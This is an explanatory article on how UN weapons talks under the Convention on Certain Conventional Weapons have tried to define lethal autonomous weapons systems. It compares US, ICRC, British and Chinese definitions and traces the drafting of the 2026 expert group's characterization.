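# Lethal autonomous weapons systems: how UN weapons talks have tried to define the term

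## The treaty, its expert meetings and the eleven guiding principles

Diplomats have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. For most of that time they had no agreed account of which weapons the term covers. Many definitions describe an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" (use force against) targets without human intervention. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), found nearly the same words in a 2012 US Defense Department directive and in a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war. This wording leaves a lot open, because people disagree about what counts as selecting.

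States that argue over the definition of LAWS are usually also arguing over their own arsenals, because the definition determines which weapons a ban would cover. A wide definition includes weapons that navies have used for decades, such as the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship. The Phalanx entered service in 1980, and more than twenty states besides the US have adopted it, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). A ban based on that definition could have covered guns on US warships. Under a narrow definition, a ban might not affect any existing weapon. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of groups that want a ban, recorded that at least sixteen states, including the US, Russia, Israel and the UK, told a UN meeting in April 2016 that LAWS did not exist yet.

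Five examples mark out the disputed ground:

- Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that, once an operator has switched it on, searches for incoming threats, tracks them and fires without further input.
- Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and dives into it.
- A homing missile fired at a preselected target steers itself, but towards one ship or aircraft that a person picked before launch.
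- A landmine explodes when a person or vehicle sets it off, and nobody chooses the particular victim.
- A decision-support system, such as the Pentagon's Project Maven, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images for human analysts, and applies no force itself.

Sari's account covers both Phalanx and Harpy. Harpy's makers openly sell it as an autonomous weapon, and the product page that Sauer cites in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) has "autonomous" in its title. The account excludes the software, because a person still has to act on what it recommends. The missile and the landmine are harder to classify. The missile does much of its own sensing and steering, but a human chose the target. No human chooses the landmine's target, though it is a stretch to say that a pressure plate selects one.

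### How the treaty works

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW) entered into force in December 1983 and has 128 parties, known as High Contracting Parties. The convention is a framework, and all its prohibitions are in five attached protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A protocol binds only the states that join it. It enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, as the parties recalled in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016).

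Any party may propose a new protocol at any time. In *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) presents this as the treaty's distinctive strength, since it lets the parties address weapons that nobody had in mind in 1980. A binding agreement on LAWS could become a sixth protocol. The parties meet every year and hold a review conference about every five years, with the sixth in December 2021 and the seventh in November 2026.

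The parties decide by consensus, which means that a decision passes only if none of them objects. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) contain a single rule on decisions, which refers to Article 8 of the convention and sets no majority for a vote. The parties were more explicit in the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), where they instructed the expert group on LAWS to work, and to adopt its report, by consensus.

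One country can therefore block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) attributes the 2021 review conference's failure to make progress on either incendiary or autonomous weapons to the consensus rule. The rule also affects smaller decisions. In November 2017 the chair offered a revised agenda after consultations about weapons used where civilians are concentrated, but the parties could not agree on it and went back to the earlier version. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted the participation of observers, and the parties held their whole annual meeting in informal mode, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. An advantage of the rule is that any text the parties adopt has no declared opponent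 among them, and they include all five permanent members of the Security Council.

### The law that already applies

New rules would add to international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its duties come up constantly. Distinction requires attackers to direct force at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take care beforehand, and in particular to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The duty of precaution is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions (not one of the CCW's protocols).

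Autonomy makes it hard to settle when an attacker should verify that a target is lawful. An operator who fires a homing missile at a particular ship can check the ship first, but one who launches a Harpy to attack enemy radars does not know which radar it will find. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the operator must complete the verification before launch. Sari thinks this cannot work, because the duty applies to the actual object under attack, which remains unidentified until the weapon finds it. The timing of verification also affects proportionality, since nobody can weigh civilian harm against the value of a target without knowing that the target is lawful.

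Article 36 of the same Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Many governments treat these legal reviews as the main safeguard. Austria objected in 2019 that each state conducts them at its own discretion, so they do nothing to build a common standard. An international panel of scientists added that reviewers would struggle with functions that rely on machine learning. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report both objections in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

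### How the subject reached the CCW

The UN first discussed lethal autonomous weapons in the Human Rights Council. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African jurist who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, issued a report that called for a moratorium on these weapons. Campaigners then pressed the CCW parties to take the matter up, according to the Arms Control Association. On 15 November 2013, about six months after Heyns had raised the issue at the council, the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts.

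The mandate covered "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (Gandenberger, 2013) describes the negotiations over this wording. France's ambassador, who chaired the consultations, proposed it. India had the phrase "in the context of the objectives and purposes" of the convention added. Cuba wanted to delete the reference to emerging technologies, but Israel and the United States refused. China then proposed adding "existing" technologies alongside emerging ones, but this also failed.

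The phrase "emerging technologies in the area of LAWS" is clumsy, but it avoided the question of what LAWS are, which a mandate to discuss LAWS themselves would have raised before the first meeting. It named a subject without setting its limits, so a government could take part without conceding that any weapon it owned was in question. The word "emerging" also shifted the focus towards future weapons. China's amendment would have invited discussion of weapons already in service, such as Phalanx, and its failure made it easier to treat LAWS as something still to come. The phrase has stayed in the mandates ever since.

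### Three years of informal meetings

Experts and delegates met for four days in May 2014 to discuss technical, ethical, legal and military questions. Boulanin and Grip report in *Humanitarian arms control* that participants disagreed over whether to define the weapons at all. France and the United States thought a definition premature because nobody was using such weapons yet. Austria and Germany wanted the meeting to produce something more substantive. France understood autonomous systems as those that need no human supervision. Sweden replied that automation and autonomy lie on a continuum, which makes any threshold hard to set. The UN's disarmament research institute suggested avoiding this problem by focusing on the critical functions, such as choosing a target and deciding to use force, rather than on how sophisticated the machine is.

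Participants disagreed even about the word "lethal". France found it useful for separating human from non-human targets. The ICRC answered that lethality is not a property of a weapon, because it also depends on how people use the weapon and how vulnerable the victim is.

Austria, Germany and Sweden said it was ethically unacceptable to let a machine decide to kill, and called for "meaningful human control". The Czech Republic countered that machines that outperform people could reduce casualties and collateral damage. *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, a report by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, presents human control as the meeting's main common ground. That seems a fair description of the mood, though nobody had worked out what the agreed phrase meant.

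Austria also proposed a moratorium on testing and development. Spain objected that this made no sense until states had jointly defined its scope, and France feared it would harm civilian research. The lack of a definition had become a reason not to act, and Russia used it in a similar way two years later, when delegations were considering a more formal body. Reaching Critical Will's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* records that the Russian delegation urged caution and pointed out that no standard definition of LAWS existed.

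The second meeting, in April 2015, lasted five days and had essentially the same mandate. Its chair, like the chair in 2014, reported in a personal capacity, so the report committed no government to anything. The parties newly allowed the third meeting, from 11 to 15 April 2016, to agree by consensus on recommendations for further work, and UNODA records that it did so. The United States still considered a formal group premature that summer, but neither it nor Russia blocked one at the Fifth Review Conference in December.

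That conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). It was "open-ended", meaning that every party could join, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups could attend. The parties gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 and made Amandeep Singh Gill of India its chair. They had planned an earlier session for April, if funding allowed, or August, but Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists only one session that year, from 13 to 17 November. The group's task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin say the parties kept this broad on purpose because, after three years of talks, they still disagreed about what the problem was. The parties asked more of the group in later mandates, but up to 2025 they had not told it to negotiate a treaty.

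### The eleven principles of 2019

In 2018 the GGE listed ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, and the annual meeting of the parties adopted the full list that November. The principles are lettered (a) to (k) and fall roughly into three groups.

Four of the principles deal with law and responsibility. International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS (a). Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine (b). States must ensure accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible human chain of command (d). Principle (c), which the group added in 2019, concerns human–machine interaction, meaning whatever people do with or to the weapon from its design to its use. This interaction may take different forms at different stages,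 and it should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. How much interaction a weapon needs depends on the setting and the weapon's capabilities.

Three more principles cover building and acquiring weapons. States must conduct legal reviews (e). They should consider physical security, protection against hacking, and the risk that the weapons spread or reach terrorist groups (f). Risk assessment should be part of the design, testing and deployment of any weapon (g).

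The remaining four principles concern policy. States should consider how the new technologies might help in upholding the law (h), a point the United States pushed hardest. They should not describe the technologies as human (i). Nothing done in the CCW should hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology (j). The CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject, since it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns (k).

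Richard Moyes went through the principles line by line in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), published by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the weapons-review rule. Moyes points out that no state had ever denied that IHL applies, so principle (a) didn't resolve any dispute. Governments and experts disagree about how far the existing rules limit autonomous weapons, and SIPRI (2021), a Stockholm peace research institute, still described that question as unresolved two years later. Moyes also objects that the principles don't mention human rights law, which matters when police use such weapons outside an armed conflict.

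Under the principles on responsibility, accountability cannot pass to a machine, so a gap in accountability is a failure of the people and institutions around the weapon, and a government cannot blame the technology. But the principles do not specify which person is accountable. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that operators, commanders and developers could each plead a limited role or the system's unpredictability, and that a court might be unable to establish criminal intent for any of them. Moyes worries instead that a commander may be formally accountable for results they could not reasonably have controlled, because superiors authorised the weapon to act with too much freedom.

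Principle (c) comes closest to the central issue, but it sets no minimum level of human-machine interaction. Moyes notes that "operational context" could mean the circumstances of one attack or something as broad as use at sea. An officer who switches on Phalanx has interacted with it, and so has a technician who programs a Harpy before launch. The principle does not specify whether either is enough. States could not agree on that in 2019, and at US insistence the group's report that year no longer used the phrase "human control" on its own.

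The eleven guiding principles also contain no prohibition. The group affirmed them as guidance for its own further work, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". France and Germany nevertheless promoted them as a political declaration through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic grouping. Moyes says this let the two governments claim to have delivered a declaration they had promised, without changing the text.

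The eleven principles do not define LAWS. Five of them repeat the 2013 phrase "emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS without explaining it. Others, such as (a), (b) and (g), apply to weapons of every kind, including both landmines and the Harpy, so they don't help distinguish between the two. Paragraph 19(a) of the GGE's 2019 report came closer to a description, but the parties did not agree on a characterization until 2026. For a while in 2019 they seemed to have a starting point, because most delegations accepted that the talks should focus on autonomy in selecting and engaging targets. Then, at a late-night session in August, the Russian delegation insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of LAWS, since many existing weapons had it.

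## National definitions and the role of the human operator

The US Defense Department wrote a definition of autonomous weapons in November 2012, a year before the CCW parties took up the subject. It needed one because its Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve some of these weapons before the armed forces develop or field them. The ICRC, Britain and China have defined the term differently, largely because they attach different consequences to the definition.

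### Directive 3000.09

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by what the operator decides:

- An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets the operator "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable.
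- A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones, so Phalanx counts as autonomous even while a sailor stands ready to stop it. Commentators often describe the human as "in the loop" (picking or approving the targets), "on the loop" (able to halt the weapon) or "out of the loop", but the directive uses none of these phrases.

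Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what counts as a specific target group. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. It excludes a general type of target, such as one model of tank. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator sends it against a tank column that scouts have just reported, but autonomous if the operator sends it to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley.

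The definitions also mix capability with intention. An autonomous weapon "can" select targets, while a semi-autonomous one "is intended to" engage only what the operator chose. The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. It can run a whole mission by itself, but an operator still makes the final decision on each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The article argues that this makes a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous in use.

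The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that are not weapons. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally approve any autonomous weapon it does cover, once before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or request further input.

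Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, and fire only at objects
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

Phalanx falls under the exemption for crewed platforms. A new weapon like Harpy would need the review because it searches for targets to attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirement in cases of urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Outsiders could not tell whether no program had met the criteria or the Pentagon had granted waivers.

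The 2023 revision changed the definitions only slightly. The 2012 text used the terms "human operator", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), and "human-supervised". The 2023 text uses "operator" and "operator-supervised", but the test is the same because the new glossary defines an operator as a person. The revision also added a definition of a specific target group and redefined target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement, rather than the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. It is easier to picture a machine making an identification than a determination, though the Pentagon did not present the edit as a change of substance. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the update was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

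The directive requires a design that leaves room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders and operators can exercise this judgment before launch, when they decide where, when and why to use the weapon, and nobody has to approve each target. Many people mistakenly believe that the directive bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop. Horowitz said that it prohibits no particular weapon, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that claimed otherwise.

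### The revision that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum asks for an update that keeps pace with AI and respects the chain of command, but it contains no instruction on the definitions. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the speed. In a letter that DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) made public, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might deliberately provoke such incidents.

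The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, one day before the GGE adopted its final report in Geneva. By early December, no public version newer than the 2023 text could be found, so nobody outside government can say whether the directive was updated or what changed. The Pentagon continued its work on autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported plans to have a new drone command running by October 2027 and did not mention a new directive. By law, the secretary of defense must notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so some legislators may know more than the public does.

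Analysts had meanwhile argued over what the update should contain. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, called for a wider definition. The directive's test concerns what a system does, whatever it is made of. The paper argues that software that combines sensor data, assigns targets to drones and decides when to strike would meet that test, yet people still apply the definition to the drone. It would therefore count as an autonomous weapon any "agent" that can select and engage targets unaided, including software that commands other weapons. It cites Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions and a battlefield management system called Delta coordinates them.

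CSIS seems right about where decisions are heading, but it also writes that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That is much broader than the directive's own definition and could include a decision-support system whose recommendations a person still has to approve.

An article in Just Security called for the directive to be clarified rather than expanded. It describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a specific formation of tanks twenty minutes after aircraft have spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt them individually as members of the original group, or whether the drones would then be choosing targets for themselves. The article also raises the question of where AI agents that plan operations for commanders would fit. The tank example is more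 troubling for the current directive because it makes it hard to apply the one distinction that decides whether a weapon needs senior review.

### The ICRC, Britain and China

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that performs the critical functions of selecting targets and applying force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, a stored description such as a radar signature. The user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC deliberately included existing weapons in its definition because experience with them can show which limits make autonomy acceptable.

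The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. To explain the limit, it gives the example of a civilian bus briefly carrying soldiers, which may be a lawful target while they are aboard but could be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it.

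Britain set a far higher threshold for autonomy. Military doctrine published in 2017 required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and to choose its own course of action to achieve a desired result. The doctrine called a machine automated if it followed preset rules, because someone who knew the rules could predict its output. Phalanx was automated by this definition, and the British government described it that way in 2018. The government had also said that it did not possess fully autonomous weapons and had no intention of developing them, but with the threshold so high, this promise did little to restrict it.

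A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that Britain's definition was out of step with those of most other governments and made it hard for the country to contribute to the international debate. The government has since moved away from defining the machine. Its 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and in 2024 the government declined another Lords committee's request to adopt an official definition.

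In April 2018, China submitted a paper to the GGE that listed five characteristics of LAWS: they are lethal, act without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. China asked delegations not to prejudge the outcome of the talks in a way that might impede AI development. That month it also backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them.

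In 2022 China used the list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and added a category of "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous but remain under human control, comply with IHL, and can be suspended by a person at any time. Some weapons fit neither category, such as a loitering munition that attacks only radars and does not learn, but that its operator cannot recall. It is not unacceptable under the five characteristics, but it does not meet the conditions for an acceptable weapon either.

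Critics object that no existing weapon meets thresholds this high. The objection is strongest against China's list. An army has little use for a weapon that it cannot stop and that kills regardless of target, and IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban would add almost nothing. The best argument for a high threshold is that the CCW mandate concerns emerging technologies, whereas a wide definition also covers uncontroversial air defences. But a government could adopt the wide definition and exempt those defences, as the Pentagon does when deciding which weapons need senior review.

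The table applies the wording of each definition to the five example systems. Governments have ruled officially on only a few of them.

| System | US (2023) | ICRC | UK (2017 doctrine) | China (2018 list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous | Automated | Not LAWS |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous | Automated | Not LAWS |
| Homing missile, preselected target | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Automated | Not LAWS |
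| Landmine | Exempt from the directive | Rudimentary autonomous weapon | Not autonomous | Not LAWS |
| Decision-support system | Exempt, not a weapon | Not an autonomous weapon | Not an autonomous weapon | Not LAWS |

No system in the table counts as autonomous under the British or Chinese definition. The US and ICRC definitions are nearly the same, although the two want opposite things from a treaty. The Pentagon can use a wide definition because the label leads only to an internal review. Britain and China attached a promise or a ban to the term, and kept their definitions narrow. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared twelve official definitions in 2022 and also found that the definitions emphasise different features and so lead to different approaches to regulation.

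### Three phrases for the human role

Since governments could not agree on how to define the machine, many delegations tried to describe what people must still do. Campaigners and many of the states that want a treaty favour "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can bear meaningful responsibility for a weapon without such control. Supporters usually want a person to understand the weapon, to limit its targets and where and how long it operates, and to be able to intervene. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the GGE to keep two such measures in its text: only a human should be able to change the weapon's targets and mission parameters, and it should be possible to deactivate the weapon.

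During the GGE's last session, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the ICRC said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects, not necessarily the weapon itself. Its remarks are in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate. By that standard, an operator could presumably control a Harpy by confining it, for a short time, to an area where all the radars are military.

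The United States prefers the phrase used in its own directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment". A 2018 US paper explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon. The phrase requires suitable design, testing and training, but does not specify how much humans must be involved. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, claims that operators must also be able to override the weapon when necessary. The directive does not go that far. It requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but only weapons defined as operator-supervised must let someone halt an attack under way.

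The Lieber article also warns about flexible standards. It describes Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza and whose operators spent as little as twenty seconds on each before authorizing a strike. Lavender is a decision-support system and a person approved the targets, so the case counts equally against the view that a human in the loop is enough.

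Some US legislators want to make the phrase more exact. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defense bill from June 2026 that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. If the bill became law, "judgment" in the US would mean much of what other countries call "control".

The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to combine the two ideas. His drafts, including *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the Lieber article, more than 70 states supported a binding standard in March 2026, using either this wording or meaningful human control. The draft would have had users limit the types of target and the duration and area of operation, but set no numerical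 limits. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Israel objected that the chair's phrase, read as a single concept, suggested continuous control over a weapon in operation.

In the last session the chair reversed the order, to "control and human judgment". Israel and Britain welcomed the change. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new one. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns, because a machine can also exercise control.

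Delegations also disagreed about how long human judgment must last. Singapore opposed a proposal that people remain able to put their judgment into effect throughout the weapon's operation. It said that an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC regarded the practical measures as a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, but Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations.

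The report that the GGE adopted on 4 September kept the reversed phrase. When in den Bosch presented the report the following week, he said that it requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and that it specifies how people exercise them. His summary, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting, contains neither "meaningful" nor "context-appropriate".

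Governments were already interpreting the requirement differently. Russia told the same meeting that human control was important but that each state should decide its form. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control. Hours before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript of that day, Turkey put on record its view that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

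## How the agreed description was drafted, word by word

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening, and to do so "in a way that results in loss of life". Aurel Sari, the law professor who wrote the study of target selection, examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

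Three sub-paragraphs qualify the description:

- 25(a) keeps a weapon inside it even if a person programmed the kinds of target to look for. A weapon falls outside if the people responsible for the attack chose the specific target or "specific group of targets".
- 25(b) keeps a weapon that can kill inside it even when someone uses the weapon only to injure people or destroy objects.
- 25(c) leaves states free to revise the description later.

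The GGE calls this a characterization because states did not want to commit themselves to a legal definition. On the first morning of the last session, Pakistan said that a characterization sets the scope of the work and does not itself prohibit, permit or require anything, according to the United Nations transcript for 31 August. It also said that no CCW protocol started from a perfect description of its subject. Delegations still fought over the wording, because the prohibitions and restrictions in later paragraphs apply only to weapons that fit the characterization.

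### "And" or "or"

Sari traces the verbs through seven years of drafts:

- 2019 report, paragraph 19(a): autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target"
- August 2024: "identify, select and engage a target", or support those tasks
- November 2024: "identify and/or select, and engage"
- May 2025: "select and engage"
- December 2025 and June 2026: "identify, select, and engage"
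- September 2026: "identifying, selecting, and engaging", after the words "capable of"

With "or", a weapon counts if it identifies, selects or engages a target by itself. A homing missile that steers itself into a ship chosen by an officer arguably engages autonomously, so it would count. With "and", a weapon must do all three by itself, and fewer weapons can. Delegations that preferred "and" wanted to keep weapons already in lawful use out of any future rules.

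The record is less consistent than either side suggested. In March 2025, supporters of "and" cited paragraph 19(a) as precedent, but that paragraph uses "or". It was also not a full definition, since it only listed autonomy in these functions among the essential characteristics of LAWS. A 2023 paper by the United States and six allies used "and" in its preamble and "or" in one of its draft articles.

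Supporters of "or" worried that "and" would leave a loophole. Suppose a drone finds a vehicle, classifies it as a tank and proposes an attack, and an operator presses "approve" within seconds without checking anything. If selecting a target means giving the final approval, the operator selected it. The drone then performs only two of the three functions and falls outside the description, even though the operator did nothing but approve its proposal.

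The chair, Robert in den Bosch, tried to end the argument in May 2025 by deleting "identify". He reasoned that a weapon normally has to identify a target before selecting it, so "select" already included identification. Many delegations liked the shorter wording. Others objected that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and feared that the change would make it harder to distinguish LAWS from other weapons.

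The ICRC then proposed restoring "identify" and defining it. This reversed its position from 2015 to 2018, when it had treated identification as part of selection. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists two revisions of the characterization and a chair's paper on the critical functions, all from 3 to 5 September 2025. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December restored the verb without the definition and added a sentence under which a weapon still fits the characterization if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers doubted this sentence was enough to prevent loopholes. Norway later called its acceptance of three cumulative verbs a big concession.

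### What it means to identify a target

Delegations were not all talking about the same thing. Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the GGE's debates:

- detecting that an object is there at all, as any radar does
- matching an object against a target profile, as Harpy does when it compares radar emissions with a library of hostile signatures
- recognising the one target that the operator chose, as a homing missile may do in its final approach
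- building the target profile before launch, which people do
- deciding that an object is a military objective in the legal sense

A weapon must now perform every function on the list to qualify, so interpreting any one verb strictly narrows the whole category. If "identify" meant legal classification, perhaps no existing weapon would qualify, but if it meant detection, it would add almost nothing to "select". Yet some delegations welcomed the verb's return in March 2026 because they associated it with the legal duty of distinction.

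The ICRC's proposed definition would have settled this. It described a process in which the system scans its surroundings and "matches a person or object against a pre-determined target profile". Although the definition disappeared in December 2025, matching is still the most plausible reading, because sub-paragraph (a) assumes that people may set the characteristics of potential targets in advance and leave the weapon to find objects that fit.

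On 31 August, South Africa suggested a stricter verb, "positively identify", to add some certainty about the target. Norway sympathised but pointed out that the change would exclude weapons too crude to identify anything positively from the characterization, and that such weapons are more worrying than accurate ones.

### Weapons sent against preselected targets

The exclusion for preselected targets dates from 5 March 2026. Some delegations had complained that the December text might cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armed forces have used lawfully for decades. In den Bosch responded with a sentence that excluded any weapon whose users choose "the specific target(s)". By June the wording had become "specific target or group of targets", and most of the disagreement that followed was about the word "group".

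Pakistan argued that commanders in practice define groups by their characteristics. If "all tanks in this valley" counts as a group, the exclusion would apply to a munition that roams the valley and picks its own tanks, which is the kind of weapon the characterization is meant to cover. The ICRC wanted the phrase "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each object. Mexico proposed dropping the reference to groups. China, by contrast, asked the GGE to delete the sentence that keeps weapons with human-set target parameters inside the characterization, because that sentence might cover ordinary missiles.

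Brazil said that a missile reaches its target within minutes, while a loitering munition might search for one particular vehicle for hours or days. By the time it strikes, the circumstances its operator assessed may have changed completely. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. That afternoon, in den Bosch added a shorter version, "and the moment of engagement", to his draft, according to the United Nations transcript of the second meeting. He kept "specific group of targets", arguing that "group of specific targets" would make the word "group" superfluous.

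The exclusion stayed in the text. Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch, as chair, explained how the GGE understood it, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Under that explanation, a specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If people give a weapon only a category and it works out for itself which objects to attack, it still falls within the characterization. The chair's statement answers most of Pakistan's objection, but the paragraph itself does not include this explanation. The statement does not cover how long a weapon may search, or what happens if a formation scatters before the weapon arrives.

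The exclusion also conflicts somewhat with the rest of the paragraph. In the same statement, in den Bosch said that what matters is what a system can do. The exclusion depends instead on what people decided before a particular attack, so the same weapon can be a LAWS in one attack and not in another. The United States already classified weapons by how an operator uses them, as it explained in its statement *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020). Classifying weapons by use works tolerably well for rules on how armies use them, but it would be awkward for a rule on making or selling them, because manufacturers don't know how a buyer will use the weapon.

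### Whether the weapon has to kill

"Lethal" had been in the name since 2013, but states never agreed on what the word added. The May 2025 draft defined it as the capacity to cause death to a person. In den Bosch removed that definition in September 2025 and kept only a clause under which a system still counts as a LAWS when it destroys objects or causes injury. He also replaced "death" with "loss of life".

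The dispute came back in the last week. Russia wanted the opening sentence to mention "causing death to a person" because the characterization would otherwise also cover attacks that damage only infrastructure, which Russia considered outside the mandate. The United States, India, Israel and South Korea preferred "with lethal force". China wanted to limit the category to weapons designed to kill people.

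Panama asked what would happen if a civilian lost a limb to an autonomous weapon but survived. Austria noted that lethality is not a category in IHL. In the United Nations transcript, Norway argues that under the Russian wording, nobody could tell whether a weapon was a LAWS until after someone had fired it. This seems the best argument against that wording. Norway also opposed a test based on design, saying that few weapons are designed specifically to kill people and that design intent is hard to prove. India and Israel nevertheless wanted to replace "can" with "designed to", which Israel considered closer to existing CCW language.

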